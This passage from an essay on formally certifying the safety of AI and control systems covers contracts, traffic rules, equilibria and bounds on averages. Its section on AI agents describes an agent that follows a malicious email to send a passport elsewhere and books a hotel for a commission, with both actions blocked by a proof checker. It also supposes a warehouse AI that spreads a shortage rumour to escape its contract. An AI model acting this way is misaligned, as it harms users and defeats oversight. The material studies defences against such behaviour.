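Some actions also have effects that no fallback can reverse. If an AI publishes instructions for making a weapon, measuring again next week may reveal the damage, but nobody can withdraw the knowledge. The certificate for an irreversible act therefore has to cover all its later consequences when the act is approved, which again requires a long horizon. A gatekeeper can use short horizons for a tax increase that the council can reverse next month, though some effects, such as a bankruptcy, may still be permanent.

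Harms that appear late cause a similar problem with reversible actions. Reported COVID-19 cases in Italy responded to a policy after about nine days, so a one-week certificate about reported cases would have allowed any policy, even removing every restriction. The model has to include infections not yet reported, and the terminal set has to limit them. This is possible for a disease with a known delay, but much harder for a change in schooling or a gradual loss of trust in courts, where nobody knows which hidden quantity to track.

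An opponent can exploit all these gaps. A program can wait until step T + 1 to open the safe, and a trader can build up a harmless-looking position during the certified period and sell after it ends. Opponents can also interfere with the observations. Casella mentions that political pressure may lead some regions to report fewer cases than they have, and a gatekeeper that relied on such reports would discard the true state from its set.

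If safety certificates overlap and each ends in a terminal set, an opponent cannot simply wait for the guarantee to expire. But this requires a nonempty robust safe set, which the one-number game lacks when the opponent's strength, D, is 1.2. Safety from the centre is then guaranteed for only 50 time units, however often the controller measures the state, and five certificates of ten units each would use up that time. Dividing the time this way helps only if someone uses it to change the game, for example by reducing D to 1.

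## Assumptions about other parties, and what happens when they fail

In the one-number game, the controller could keep the system safe forever if the opponent agreed to push with a strength of at most 1. People rely on such restraint all the time. A driver passes a lorry on a narrow road expecting it to keep to its own side, and a bank lends out deposits because its customers rarely all want their money on the same day. A verifier can write expectations like these into a proof. This shrinks the disturbance set, so the gatekeeper may find actions it can permit, but the proof holds only if people behave as expected.

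### What a contract promises

An *assume-guarantee contract* is a promise that a component will meet its guarantee as long as its environment meets a stated assumption. Let A contain every history in which the environment meets the assumption, and G every history in which the component meets the guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if every history it can produce lies in

G ∪ (not A)

so that either the guarantee holds or the assumption has failed. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) likens contracts to the datasheets that come with electronic parts. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define two checks. A contract is *consistent* if some component could satisfy it and *compatible* if some environment could meet its assumption. Without the check for compatibility,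 a designer could prove any guarantee at all by assuming something impossible.

The contract for the warehouse that orders 60 − x units a week assumes that customers take 8 to 12 units a week and that every order arrives in the same week. It guarantees a stock of 48 to 52 units. The supplier's contract guarantees delivery within the week and assumes that no order exceeds 12 units. If another supplier promises the same for orders of up to 20 units, that contract *refines* the old one, because it assumes less and guarantees as much. The warehouse manager can then switch suppliers without redoing any proof.

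To combine two contracts, an analyst first widens each guarantee to include every history in which its own assumption fails. If G₁ and G₂ are the widened guarantees, the combined contract is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂
A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (not G)

The term "not G" means that the surroundings don't have to provide what the components already provide for each other. But the formula leaves a gap in the warehouse's case. If the manager places an oversized order and the supplier fails to deliver it, each has broken the other's assumption, so neither has broken a contract. The combined assumption has to exclude this history unless the analyst can show that it never happens.

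### When circular promises hold

The manager keeps orders small as long as deliveries arrive, and the supplier delivers as long as orders stay small. Concluding that both will happen looks circular. According to *A Logical View of Composition*, such reasoning is unsound in general but can be sound for safety properties, which can fail only at a definite moment.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows the difference with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. The first program keeps c at 0 as long as d stays at 0, and the second does the reverse, so both variables stay at 0. The same reasoning fails if "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1". Each program still satisfies its contract, because c will become 1 if d does and d will become 1 if c does, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

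The reasoning works for "always 0" because each program can break its guarantee only after the other has broken its own, so neither can fail first. The same is true at the warehouse if demand stays in its range. An oversized order can only follow a failed delivery in an earlier week, and a delivery can fail only after an oversized order, so neither ever happens.

Agreements between people work similarly. If two countries each promise not to attack unless the other has attacked, and both keep their word, there will be no war. But if each promises to disarm once the other has, both can keep their word without ever disarming.

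In continuous time, even a safety promise can fail without either side going first. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, give an example that includes the rule

x′ = ∛w

where w is the input and x, which starts at 0, is the output. If the input stays at 0, so does the output. But if the output becomes the system's own input, x can stay at 0 or follow (2t/3)^(3/2), which also starts at 0 and satisfies the equation. At every moment after the start, the guarantee and the assumption have both already failed.

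Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud prove that circular reasoning is valid if the guarantee always outlasts the assumption by at least a short time. A designer can often achieve this by proving a slightly looser guarantee that still fits inside the assumption, so in practice each side should promise a little more than the other needs.

### Two shops that watch each other

Sometimes the size of one party's guarantee depends on the size of the other's. Suppose two shops adjust their prices every week. Let x and y be the percentages by which their prices differ from normal. Each shop follows a fraction a of its rival's last change, and its own costs add a shock of up to 2 points in either direction:

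x(t+1) = a·y(t) + v(t)
y(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

If the second shop stays within p per cent of its normal price, the first stays within ap + 2 per cent. *Compositional Set Invariance in Network Systems with Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018) calls this a *parameterized* contract, because the guaranteed bound is a function of the assumed one. The two contracts fit together if each shop's guarantee is at least as tight as its rival's assumption:

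ap + 2 ≤ p

If a is below 1, the smallest bound that works is 2/(1 − a).

| Share of the rival's change that each shop follows | Tightest bound both can promise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 per cent |
| 0.9 | 20 per cent |
| 0.99 | 200 per cent |
| 1 or more | None |

If the shops follow different fractions, a and b, a bound exists only when ab is below 1. This is the simplest case of the small-gain theorem from control engineering. The bound for 0.99 is already vacuous for price cuts, since no price can fall by more than 100 per cent.

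The main attraction of contracts is that each shop can prove its part without knowing how the other sets prices. The parameterized form also provides a bound after a breach, when an ordinary contract would guarantee nothing. For example, when a is 0.5 and the second shop breaks its promise by moving its price 10 per cent, the first shop's bound widens from 4 per cent to 7 per cent.

### Traffic law

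Certifying a car for an ordinary road requires assumptions about other drivers. A car that accelerates sideways at 8 metres per second squared, roughly the limit of its tyres on a dry road, crosses a 3.5-metre lane in less than a second. If the proof had to cover every such swerve by another driver, the gatekeeper would never let a car drive past oncoming traffic.

In 2020, Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower goal, which they call *legal safety*. The automated car must not cause an accident as long as other road users obey traffic law. Their software computes all the places each road user could lawfully occupy over the next few seconds and checks the car's plan against them.

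The table below gives a simplified calculation of how much the law helps. The car starts at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour. In the middle column, it can accelerate at 8 metres per second squared in any direction. In the last column, it stays in its 3.5-metre lane, does not reverse and keeps to a limit of 14 metres per second, but may brake as hard as it can.

| Seconds ahead | Area the car's centre could be in, physically | Area it could be in, lawfully |
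|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m² | 14 m² |
| 2 | 804 m² | 55 m² |
| 3 | 4,072 m² | 104 m² |
| 5 | 31,416 m² | 202 m² |

After five seconds, the lawful area is less than 1 per cent of the physical one. It also lies entirely in one lane, so a car in the next lane can drive past with a valid certificate.

Pek and colleagues combine this prediction with a fallback manoeuvre that the software verifies in advance. In tests on recorded urban traffic, the automated car made only safe manoeuvres, even when its planner ignored other road users entirely. But the recorded road users could not react to the automated car, just as the pedestrians in Trautman's video could not react to his robot.

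Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, had taken a related approach at the car-technology company Mobileye. Their rules, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* or RSS, turn ordinary duties of care into formulas. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and v_f is the speed of the car in front. The car behind responds after a time ρ, during which it may accelerate at a, and then brakes at b or harder. The contract assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than B.

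Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ at 1 second, a at 2 metres per second squared and b at 4. If B is 8, the car behind must leave 56.5 metres. If the designer assumes the driver in front will brake no harder than 4, 31.5 metres is enough. The distance rises to 81.5 metres if the car in front might stop instantly.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion, to prove that RSS prevents collisions along the lane. It also translates the model into code for simulations and derives monitors that compare the two. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. It adds that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

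When somebody breaks the rules, RSS still guarantees that the automated car will not be to blame, but it does not guarantee that a crash will be avoided. In the example with B at 8 m/s², suppose the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead. The car behind then needs a gap of 61.5 metres but has only 56.5, so it hits the stationary car at about 23 kilometres per hour. RSS also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

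When software from Althoff's group detects a road user breaking a rule, it stops assuming that this road user will follow that rule. The area it predicts the road user could occupy then grows, and the planner has to leave more room. This helps after the breach has begun, but the last certificate issued before the breach did not cover a driver who swerves without warning.

Traffic suits this method unusually well. The horizon is a few seconds, a car can usually stop, nearly everyone wants to avoid a crash, and the law forbids most of the dangerous movements. In many other settings, the dangerous conduct is legal. Eighty households can legally buy a warehouse's whole stock on the same morning, and every customer of a bank can ask for their money at once, so restricting the set of possible behaviour to what is lawful would not narrow it.

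### Self-interest

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) points out that if all the world's drivers conspired to kill a self-driving car's passenger, the best plan would be to keep the car locked in a garage. Real drivers have other goals, such as getting home. *Rational verification* takes such goals into account. The analyst writes down what each party wants and works out what will happen if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

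*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a program that can check whether a claim holds in at least one equilibrium or in every one. The analyst describes the system, the parties' goals and the claim in formal languages. EVE can also check whether an equilibrium exists and produce strategies for the parties.

A safety certificate requires the claim to hold in every equilibrium, and there may be too many equilibria for rational verification to rule out much. The two warehouses that compete on price, for example, may keep their prices either low or high in equilibrium. A bank with enough money for normal withdrawals can have one equilibrium in which customers leave their money in and another in which they all withdraw it because they expect everyone else to. Rational verification therefore cannot rule out a bank run, although it can rule out drivers who ram other cars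 for no reason.

It also takes a great deal of computation. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, compare it with ordinary model checking, which asks what a system will do without considering anyone's goals. Ordinary checking takes polynomial time for some specification languages. For goals in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about what happens next, always or eventually, the main problems of rational verification are 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed grows roughly like

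2^(2^n)

for a problem of size n. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and about 10^308 when n is 10. Gutierrez and colleagues show that the cost falls to polynomial memory, and sometimes polynomial time, if the goals follow a restricted pattern: if certain things keep happening, then certain other things keep happening. Many practical goals fit this pattern.

Even if a Nash equilibrium were easier to compute, the assumption that the parties play one could still fail. An equilibrium rules out conspiracies and mistakes. The analyst must also know what everyone wants, and one driver who wants a crash is enough to invalidate the result. Players who are still learning may never reach an equilibrium, as the models of rock-paper-scissors showed.

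*Assume-guarantee synthesis* relies less on equilibrium. Given two parties with separate specifications, it looks for a program for each party that works with any program meeting the other party's specification. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, explain that methods based on equilibria may fail when another party switches to a different but equally correct program.

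### Asking for as little as possible

A designer may prefer to start from the goal and work out what other people would have to do. Chatterjee and colleagues compute this assumption from the specification alone. They represent the interaction as a graph of moves and treat the other people as the environment. They delete as few of the environment's moves as possible to stop it from forcing an immediate violation, then require it to make certain other moves again and again if it keeps getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of these requirements is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A set from which nothing can be removed is often easier to find.

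The least demanding assumption is hard even to define. In the example of a program that must grant requests but not straight after a cancellation, the designer could assume that users never cancel, but the resulting program would ignore the cancel signal. A better assumption is that, after a request, the user will eventually stop cancelling unless the program has already granted the request. Chatterjee and colleagues find infinitely many workable assumptions between two of their candidates, and show that sometimes no single assumption is weakest.

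For the warehouse the answer is simple if the manager only has to avoid running out. From a stock of 50, with orders of up to 20 a week, the manager can succeed exactly when total demand over the first k weeks never exceeds

50 + 20k

This allows several weeks of demand at 30, which the range of 8 to 12 does not. But it applies to everyone's purchases combined, so no household could tell whether it was complying. The least demanding assumption about a society may therefore make a poor law, because a stricter rule would be easier to follow and enforce. For example, the 80 households could take turns, with 20 of them allowed to buy one unit each in any week.

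### Keeping a promise by breaking its assumption

A contract requires nothing of a system once its assumption fails, so a system can satisfy the contract by making the assumption fail. Bloem and colleagues imagine a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets hurt. If the match is going badly, the coach can keep the promise by injuring one of them.

Software can also satisfy a specification by making its assumptions fail. In one of their examples, a program must grant every request in the next step, assuming that the user never stops making requests and never repeats one before it is granted. A program that never grants anything satisfies this specification. After the first request, the user must either repeat it without a grant or stop making requests, and both break the assumption.

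A gatekeeper could make this mistake with an AI that manages the warehouse. Suppose the certificate guarantees only that stock will stay in range while demand is between 8 and 12. If the AI starts a rumour of a shortage and demand moves outside those limits, the AI has not violated the certificate, and the contract no longer constrains what it does.

One repair requires the system to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment has broken a safety assumption. The program that grants nothing fails this requirement because it breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks an assumption. But if the program only has to grant each request *eventually*, it can still grant nothing, because there is no moment at which it has broken that guarantee.

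A stricter repair bans any assumption that the system could make false. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls the permitted assumptions *ensurable*, and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) builds a similar condition into its definition of an assumption. Testing the condition for a linear temporal logic formula is again 2EXPTIME-complete. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) looks only for positions from which a system could falsify its safety assumptions, so that a designer can examine them.

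This test would not catch the rumour, however. It checks only whether the environment *could* keep the assumption whatever the system does, and customers could always ignore a rumour and go on buying their usual amount. The verifier needs to know whether they actually would, and that requires a model of how people respond to rumours, the kind of model the assumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

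### People who adapt to the policy

An assumption can also fail even when nobody is trying to break it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised predicting a new policy's effects with equations fitted to past data. Those equations describe how people behaved under the old policy, and people who understand the new one will behave differently. For example, high inflation often went with low unemployment in past data. If a government tried to keep unemployment low by creating steady inflation, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the old relationship would disappear.

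For a verifier, the *Lucas critique* means that the disturbance set W depends on the policy π. A proof that π is safe must use W(π), but the available data come from the old policy. A designer has to find a policy that is safe against the behaviour it causes.

Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues studied this problem for machine learning in 2020, under the name *performative prediction*. A bank that predicts defaults and sets interest rates accordingly may change who defaults. The bank can retrain its model on the new data, deploy it and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data that result from using it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if

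ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, and γ and β describe the shape of the loss function that the training minimises. Retraining therefore works if people react mildly enough.

This is reassuring for prediction but less so for worst-case bounds. Stability means the model fits the behaviour it causes, and that behaviour may still be harmful. The theorem's measure of shifts also gives little weight to rare changes. If one person in a million starts to act very differently, the data hardly change, but a set that must include everyone's possible behaviour grows as much as if the whole population had changed.

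Pedestrians may adapt to automated cars in this way. Adam Millard-Ball used the game of chicken to argue in 2018 that pedestrians could step into the road without fear if they know that such cars always stop. The aggressive drivers in Dalrymple and colleagues' example might likewise cut in closer to a car they expect to give way. Suppose designers leave room for the deepest cut-in they have seen, and drivers cut in by 2 metres plus a fraction a of the room the car leaves. The arithmetic is the same as for the two shops. If a is 0.5, repeated updates settle at 4 metres. If a is 1 or more, no amount of room is enough, and the car gets stuck like the freezing robot.

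### Parties who gain from a breach

An opponent can learn from a published assumption exactly what the proof leaves out. Some insurance fraudsters pull in front of another car and brake hard so that it hits them. RSS can be used to show that an automated car that followed its rules was not to blame. This may defeat the insurance claim, but the car's passengers have still been in a crash.

Penalties can make such breaches less attractive. If a breach earns g, and the offender pays a penalty F with probability q, it is unprofitable on average when

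qF > g

A shop that gains $100,000 by breaking a price agreement, with a one in four chance of being caught, should face a penalty of more than $400,000. If the shop owns only $300,000, no fine can deter it. Penalties alone also don't shrink a worst-case set, because the shop can still break the agreement. The verifier must also assume that the shop cares about money and can estimate its chances of being caught, which leads back to rational verification.

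Many of the people in a social model also haven't promised anything. For example, the 80 households never signed a contract with the warehouse. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, advises designers to expect that users will make mistakes, game the system and use it in unintended ways.

### Preparing for a breach

When there is a contract, monitoring can warn that something is wrong and also show which side failed. If the warehouse runs out, the records show whether demand went outside its range or the manager ordered too little. The system also needs a way to cope with the breach.

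Bloem and colleagues describe an air-traffic system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a system that only satisfies its contract could stop serving planes altogether. A better one would slow down slightly or turn one plane away. They discuss *robust* synthesis, which tries to ensure that small breaches of the assumptions cause only small failures, and *k-resilient* synthesis, which keeps the guarantee through up to k breaches if the system then has enough time to recover.

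The warehouse can already withstand a short panic. Its manager orders 60 − x or 20 units, whichever is less. If demand jumps to 30, the stock at the end of the next four weeks is 30, 20, 10 and 0, and the warehouse runs short in the fifth. From 0, six weeks of demand at 12 or less bring the stock back to at least 48. The manager can therefore offer a second guarantee that covers breaches of the first assumption, as long as no panic lasts more than four weeks and at least six normal weeks follow each one.

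Bloem and colleagues also mention controllers that call for a human when the environment starts to behave as a worst-case opponent would. This avoids alarms over threats that never materialise. Calling a human only helps if that person can do something the controller cannot. *Science of Safe AI* lists how to design systems that degrade gracefully as an open question.

The strongest response is to have a machine or institution enforce the assumption as a rule. If the tills block sales above a total of 20 units a week, demand on the stock cannot exceed 20, whatever customers believe or want. The manager can then guarantee that the warehouse never owes goods. But in a panic some households will go home with nothing, which may be the harm the guarantee was supposed to prevent. Whoever writes the specification has to state whether rationing protects the customers as well as the stock level.

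### Contracts for AI agents

Rules are easier to enforce on AI agents, because an agent usually acts by calling software tools and another program can inspect each call. Xiao and colleagues built such a program, ContrAgent, for agents based on language models. One of their example contracts assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. ContrAgent reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee, and blocks any event that would permanently violate either, so the agent is still restricted when an assumption fails.

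ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges, classifiers and other guardrails on four benchmarks, some with live agents and others with recorded behaviour. It gave the same verdict every time and took far less time per call than they did when checking live. But it can judge only what appears in the record, and if an agent must do something "eventually", it cannot tell that the agent has failed until the session ends.

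In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an AI agent to prove, before each tool call, that the limits set for it will hold for every response that the tool's model allows. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

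In the example session, the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, and it tries to send the passport elsewhere, following instructions in a malicious email. The Airlock blocks both calls without detecting the motive behind either. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold for any agent, however hostile, and have formalised the work in the proof language Lean 4.

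This bound is sound and still permits useful work because it promises little about other people. The contract doesn't assume that the consulate will grant the visa. If the consulate refuses, the Airlock ends the contract and returns the €300 the family deposited for the agency's fee. The remaining assumptions concern the Airlock's software, the proof checker and the tool descriptions. If a booking service charged more than its description allows, the family could lose more than €2,000 even though every proof was correct. The rating comes from an AI model that both sides chose in advance, so the guarantee covers the recorded number, not the hotel's quality.

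Penalties work less well on AI agents than on people, so prevention matters more. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that users typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, which makes sanctions against the agent itself pointless. Its contracts set budgets for resources such as computation, and a violation automatically ends the agent's run. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the company behind an agent may still be liable, but compensation cannot undo every harm.

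None of this work yet establishes what happens when many agents rely on one another's promises. Ciliberto and colleagues develop their method for one agent under one contract, and Xiao and colleagues describe theirs as a first step toward combining contracts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no general method for verifying arbitrary groups of agents part by part. It lists collusion and cascading failures among the problems that checks on individual agents can miss. It also treats contracts between language-model agents as an open challenge because the agents' outputs are hard to characterize precisely. Two such agents may each stay within their budgets and permissions while reacting to each other as the shops do when *a* is above 1.

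## Bounds on totals, averages and long-run regions

If the starting point of the logistic map is known only to within a millionth, nobody can say where x will be at step 50, but its average over many steps is easy to bound. Each x turns into 4x(1 − x). Over a long run, the average of the new values equals the average of the old ones, because the two lists differ only in their first and last entries. So

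mean(x) = 4 mean(x) − 4 mean(x²)

and therefore mean(x²) = ¾ mean(x). The mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, so mean(x) is at most ¾. This is true for every starting point, and nobody could improve it, because a run that starts at ¾ stays there. For almost every other start the average is ½. A certificate about the average can therefore remain informative long after every certificate about x itself has become vacuous.

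### A region that trajectories do not leave

The Lorenz equations allow a similar argument about where the state can go. Let V be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38):

V = x² + y² + (z − 38)²

With the usual values of σ, r and β, a few lines of algebra give

V′ ≤ −2(V − 1,540.3)

Whenever V is above 1,540.3, it falls, and the excess shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t). Every trajectory therefore ends up inside, or arbitrarily close to, a ball of radius about 39.25, and a trajectory that starts inside the ball never leaves.

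Zhang's starting box around (15, 15, 36) lies well inside this ball. Two established solvers could no longer track the box by time 4, but the ball bounds x and y between −39.25 and 39.25, and z between −1.25 and 77.25, forever. These bounds don't determine where in the ball the state will be.

A ball is a crude shape for this purpose. Goluskin (2018), in *Bounding extrema over global attractors using polynomial optimization*, lets a computer choose V to suit the quantity of interest, Φ. The computer looks for a polynomial V that is at least as large as Φ everywhere and satisfies

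V′ ≤ −(V − C)/λ

for some positive λ. In the long run Φ then cannot exceed C, and the computer makes C as small as it can. Where Goluskin could check the bounds against actual trajectories, they were correct to at least three digits once V had degree four or six.

These bounds apply only at late times. A trajectory that starts at z = 200 exceeds the limit of 77.25 before it settles down, and a society may likewise start in a crisis. *Bounding extreme events in nonlinear dynamics using convex optimization* (2019) instead bounds the highest value that Φ reaches from a given set of starting points. It also uses the same functions to locate the regions where the worst trajectories spend their time before Φ peaks.

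A system may also have more than one long-run outcome. If a bank can end up either with calm customers or in a run, a bound over both outcomes must include the run. Goluskin can bound one outcome separately, but only after finding a region that lies entirely on that outcome's side of the boundary between them and captures the trajectories of interest. He warns that this boundary is typically unknown and may be a fractal.

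### Averages along every trajectory

For the Lorenz system, the counterpart of shifting the list by one step is that the rate of change of any smooth function V averages to zero. Over a period T, the average of V′ is the difference between the last and first values of V, divided by T, and on a bounded trajectory this vanishes as T grows. Taking V to be x²/2, z and (y² + z²)/2 in turn gives

mean(xy) = mean(x²)
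mean(xy) = β mean(z)
mean(y²) = β (r mean(z) − mean(z²))

The average of (x − y)² cannot be negative. Expanding it and substituting these equations gives

mean(z²) ≤ (r − 1) mean(z)

so mean(z) is at most r − 1, or 27. Goluskin (2016), in *Bounding averages rigorously using semidefinite programming*, credits this bound to Malkus. The system attains it at two unstable resting points, while a typical chaotic run averages about 23.5.

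Few quantities give way to three lucky choices of V, so Goluskin again leaves the search to a computer. To prove that the average of Φ is at most U, it is enough to find a V for which

U − Φ − V′ ≥ 0

at every point of the space. Checking whether a polynomial is never negative is NP-hard in general. The computer instead tries to write the left side as a sum of squares of other polynomials, which obviously cannot be negative and which standard optimisation software can find. Interval arithmetic then removes the risk that rounding has produced a false bound. Goluskin bounded 18 averages in this way. Seven of the upper bounds are exact, and the other 11 exceed the largest known average by less than 1 per cent.

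Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering (2017) prove in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems* that, if the trajectories stay in a bounded region, some V brings the bound as close as one likes to the true maximum. The theorem does not guarantee that V is a polynomial of manageable size, or that a sum-of-squares search will find it. Such a search worked very well for the average of z⁴ in the Lorenz system.

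| Degree of V | Proven limit on the average of z⁴ |
|---|---|
| 4 | 635,908 |
| 6 | 595,152 |
| 8 | 592,935 |
| 10 | 592,827.568 |
| 12 | 592,827.344 |

The shortest repeating orbit has an average of 592,827.338, so the last bound leaves almost no room for improvement.

A bound on an average also limits how often extremes occur. Since 45⁴ is about 4.1 million, z can exceed 45 at most 14.5 per cent of the time in the long run. The next table shows which specifications these bounds can settle for a Lorenz system that starts inside the ball.

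| Unsafe outcome | What the bounds prove |
|---|---|
| z ever exceeds 80 | Impossible |
| z averages more than 27 in the long run | Impossible |
| z exceeds 45 more than 15 per cent of the time | Impossible in the long run |
| z ever exceeds 40 | Nothing, and chaotic runs do it again and again |
| z exceeds 40 at time 1,000 | Nothing, and ordinary measurements cannot settle it either |

A gatekeeper can use the region or the average only if the people who wrote the specification care about outcomes like those in the first three rows. Such a bound may suit a dam that must never overflow, because engineers can move the unsafe set outside the region by building the dam higher than any water level in it. There are fewer chances to do this in a society.

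The method also needs equations with few variables. A degree-four polynomial in 80 variables, one for each household near the warehouse, has about 1.9 million coefficients, so a verifier who wants to cover a large population has to replace the individuals with a few totals.

### When people average out

Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI limit it to behaviour that averages out over large numbers. Statisticians can say fairly exactly when this happens. Suppose n people each answer yes or no, and each says yes with probability p. If every pair of answers has correlation ρ, the share of people who say yes has variance

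p(1 − p) × [ 1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n) ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the population grows, but the second tends to ρ. The table gives the largest possible standard deviation, which occurs when p is one half.

| People | Independent choices | Pairwise correlation of 0.01 | No probabilities assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Any share from 0 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | Any share from 0 to 1 |
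| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | Any share from 0 to 1 |

If a million people choose independently, the chance that the share who say yes misses its expected value by more than half a percentage point is less than one in 10²¹. This bound would satisfy Dalrymple's version of the guarantee, which caps a probability, but it is not a worst-case bound, since all million could still say yes. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair of choices, a million people are about as predictable as 100 independent ones, and adding more people does not help.

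A correlation that small is easy to miss, and the possible outcomes can be much worse than a standard deviation of 0.05 suggests. Suppose that in 99 weeks out of 100 everybody tosses their own coin, and in the remaining week everybody copies a single toss. The correlation between any two people is exactly 0.01, but the whole population does the same thing about once every two years on average. No such week occurs in 59 per cent of years, and the records for those years are indistinguishable from records of independent choices.

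Herding correlates people's choices through imitation, as when visitors to Music Lab downloaded what earlier visitors had downloaded. Choices can also become correlated through coordination, when people have incentives to act alike, as in a bank run. Both kinds of correlation depend on what people see, so they can stay near zero for years and then rise to near one in a panic.

An AI system can also be the common cause. If it sends the same forecast to a million people, or a million people ask it for advice, their errors no longer cancel. A certificate that relies on averaging must therefore show that the proposed action leaves people's choices nearly independent, and data from before the action cannot show this.

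### Epidemics with an unknown rate

A *mean-field* model tracks the share of the population in each condition and lets those shares influence what individuals do. It can therefore represent some kinds of contagion without tracking individuals. According to *Mean-field Approximation for Stochastic Population Processes in Networks under Imperfect Information* (2021), it is well known that the behavior of a large population approaches the solution of a differential equation if everyone can observe everyone else. Real networks need separate treatment because people in them don't observe everyone else.

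Bortolussi and Gast (2016), in *Mean Field Approximation of Uncertain Stochastic Models*, add a parameter ϑ that nobody knows exactly. They distinguish a parameter that is constant but unknown from one that may change at any moment within its range. For the varying kind, the model gives a set of possible directions at each state, F(x), and the population may follow any path that satisfies

x′ ∈ F(x)

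Mathematicians call this a *differential inclusion*. Bortolussi and Gast prove that, as the population grows, its behaviour converges to the set of such paths. The parameter ϑ may depend on the whole history, so the result covers an opponent who watches the population and adjusts ϑ in response. The proof applies in the limit of infinite population, so a certificate for an actual city would also need a bound on the random error that remains at finite size.

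The main example is an epidemic. Infected people recover at rate 5, and recovered people lose their immunity at rate 1. Susceptible people catch the disease from outside at rate 0.1 and from others at a rate of ϑ times the infected share, where ϑ lies between 1 and 10.

If ϑ is constant, the infected share in the model settles at between 2.1 and 9.2 per cent, depending on the value of ϑ. If ϑ can vary, it may stay at 1 until the population has settled and then jump to 10. The infected share then climbs to nearly 18 per cent, about twice the highest long-run level for any constant rate. This happens because the quiet period leaves more people to infect: 87 per cent are susceptible, compared with 45 per cent if ϑ had been 10 all along.

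A verifier who tested every constant rate from 1 to 10 would thus approve a hospital with beds for 10 per cent of the population, which could overflow. Bortolussi and Gast also computed the schedule that produces the most infections at time 3, starting with 30 per cent infected. It keeps ϑ at its minimum until time 2.25 and then switches to the maximum. Few people would guess the schedule that produces the fewest infections at time 3, in which ϑ starts low, rises to its maximum at time 0.7 and drops again at 2.2.

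The tightness of the bound also depends on how the verifier computes the set. A simple method bounds each share separately, which gives a box. This works well when ϑ lies between 1 and 2, but the box becomes loose when the upper limit is 5. When the limit is 6, the box covers every infected share from 0 to 100 per cent by time 4. The true set is far smaller, since the long-run share stays below 20 per cent even when ϑ can reach 10.

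Bortolussi and Gast get much tighter results from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a tool from control theory that gives conditions any extreme path must meet. A program could in theory return a path that meets these conditions but is not the worst, so anyone who needs a strict guarantee would still want an outer bound as a check.

*Over-Approximation of Fluid Models* (2017) treats a related epidemic model in which the recovery rate is uncertain. The modeller supplies an expected rate for each moment and a limit on how far the true rate may differ from it. The limit can be narrow for next week and wide for next year. This seems a sensible way to describe a society, though someone still has to justify the limits.

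### Bounds that need no theory of behaviour

The epidemic is hard to bound because a higher infection rate causes more infections now but leaves fewer people to infect later. Such reversals cannot happen in a *monotone* system, where raising any part of the state or any input never lowers any part of a later state. An analyst can therefore bound a monotone system with two runs, one with the initial state and all inputs at their lowest and one with them at their highest. Every other possible run lies between these two.

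Suppose people who recover from a disease are immediately susceptible again, and nobody catches it from outside. With a recovery rate of 5 and a transmission rate ϑ between 1 and 10, this model is monotone. The run with ϑ held at 1 ends with nobody infected, and the run with ϑ held at 10 ends with 50 per cent infected. The long-run share therefore lies between 0 and 50 per cent however ϑ varies within its range, so the analyst doesn't have to search for the worst schedule.

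Debts between banks are monotone as well. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published the standard model in 2001. Bank i owes a total of L_i, has outside assets worth c_i, and pays

p_i = min( L_i, c_i + what other banks pay it )

A bank in default hands over everything it has, and its creditors share this in proportion to what it owes them. *Limited liability* means that a bank never pays more than it has. If one bank has more money, no bank in the network pays less.

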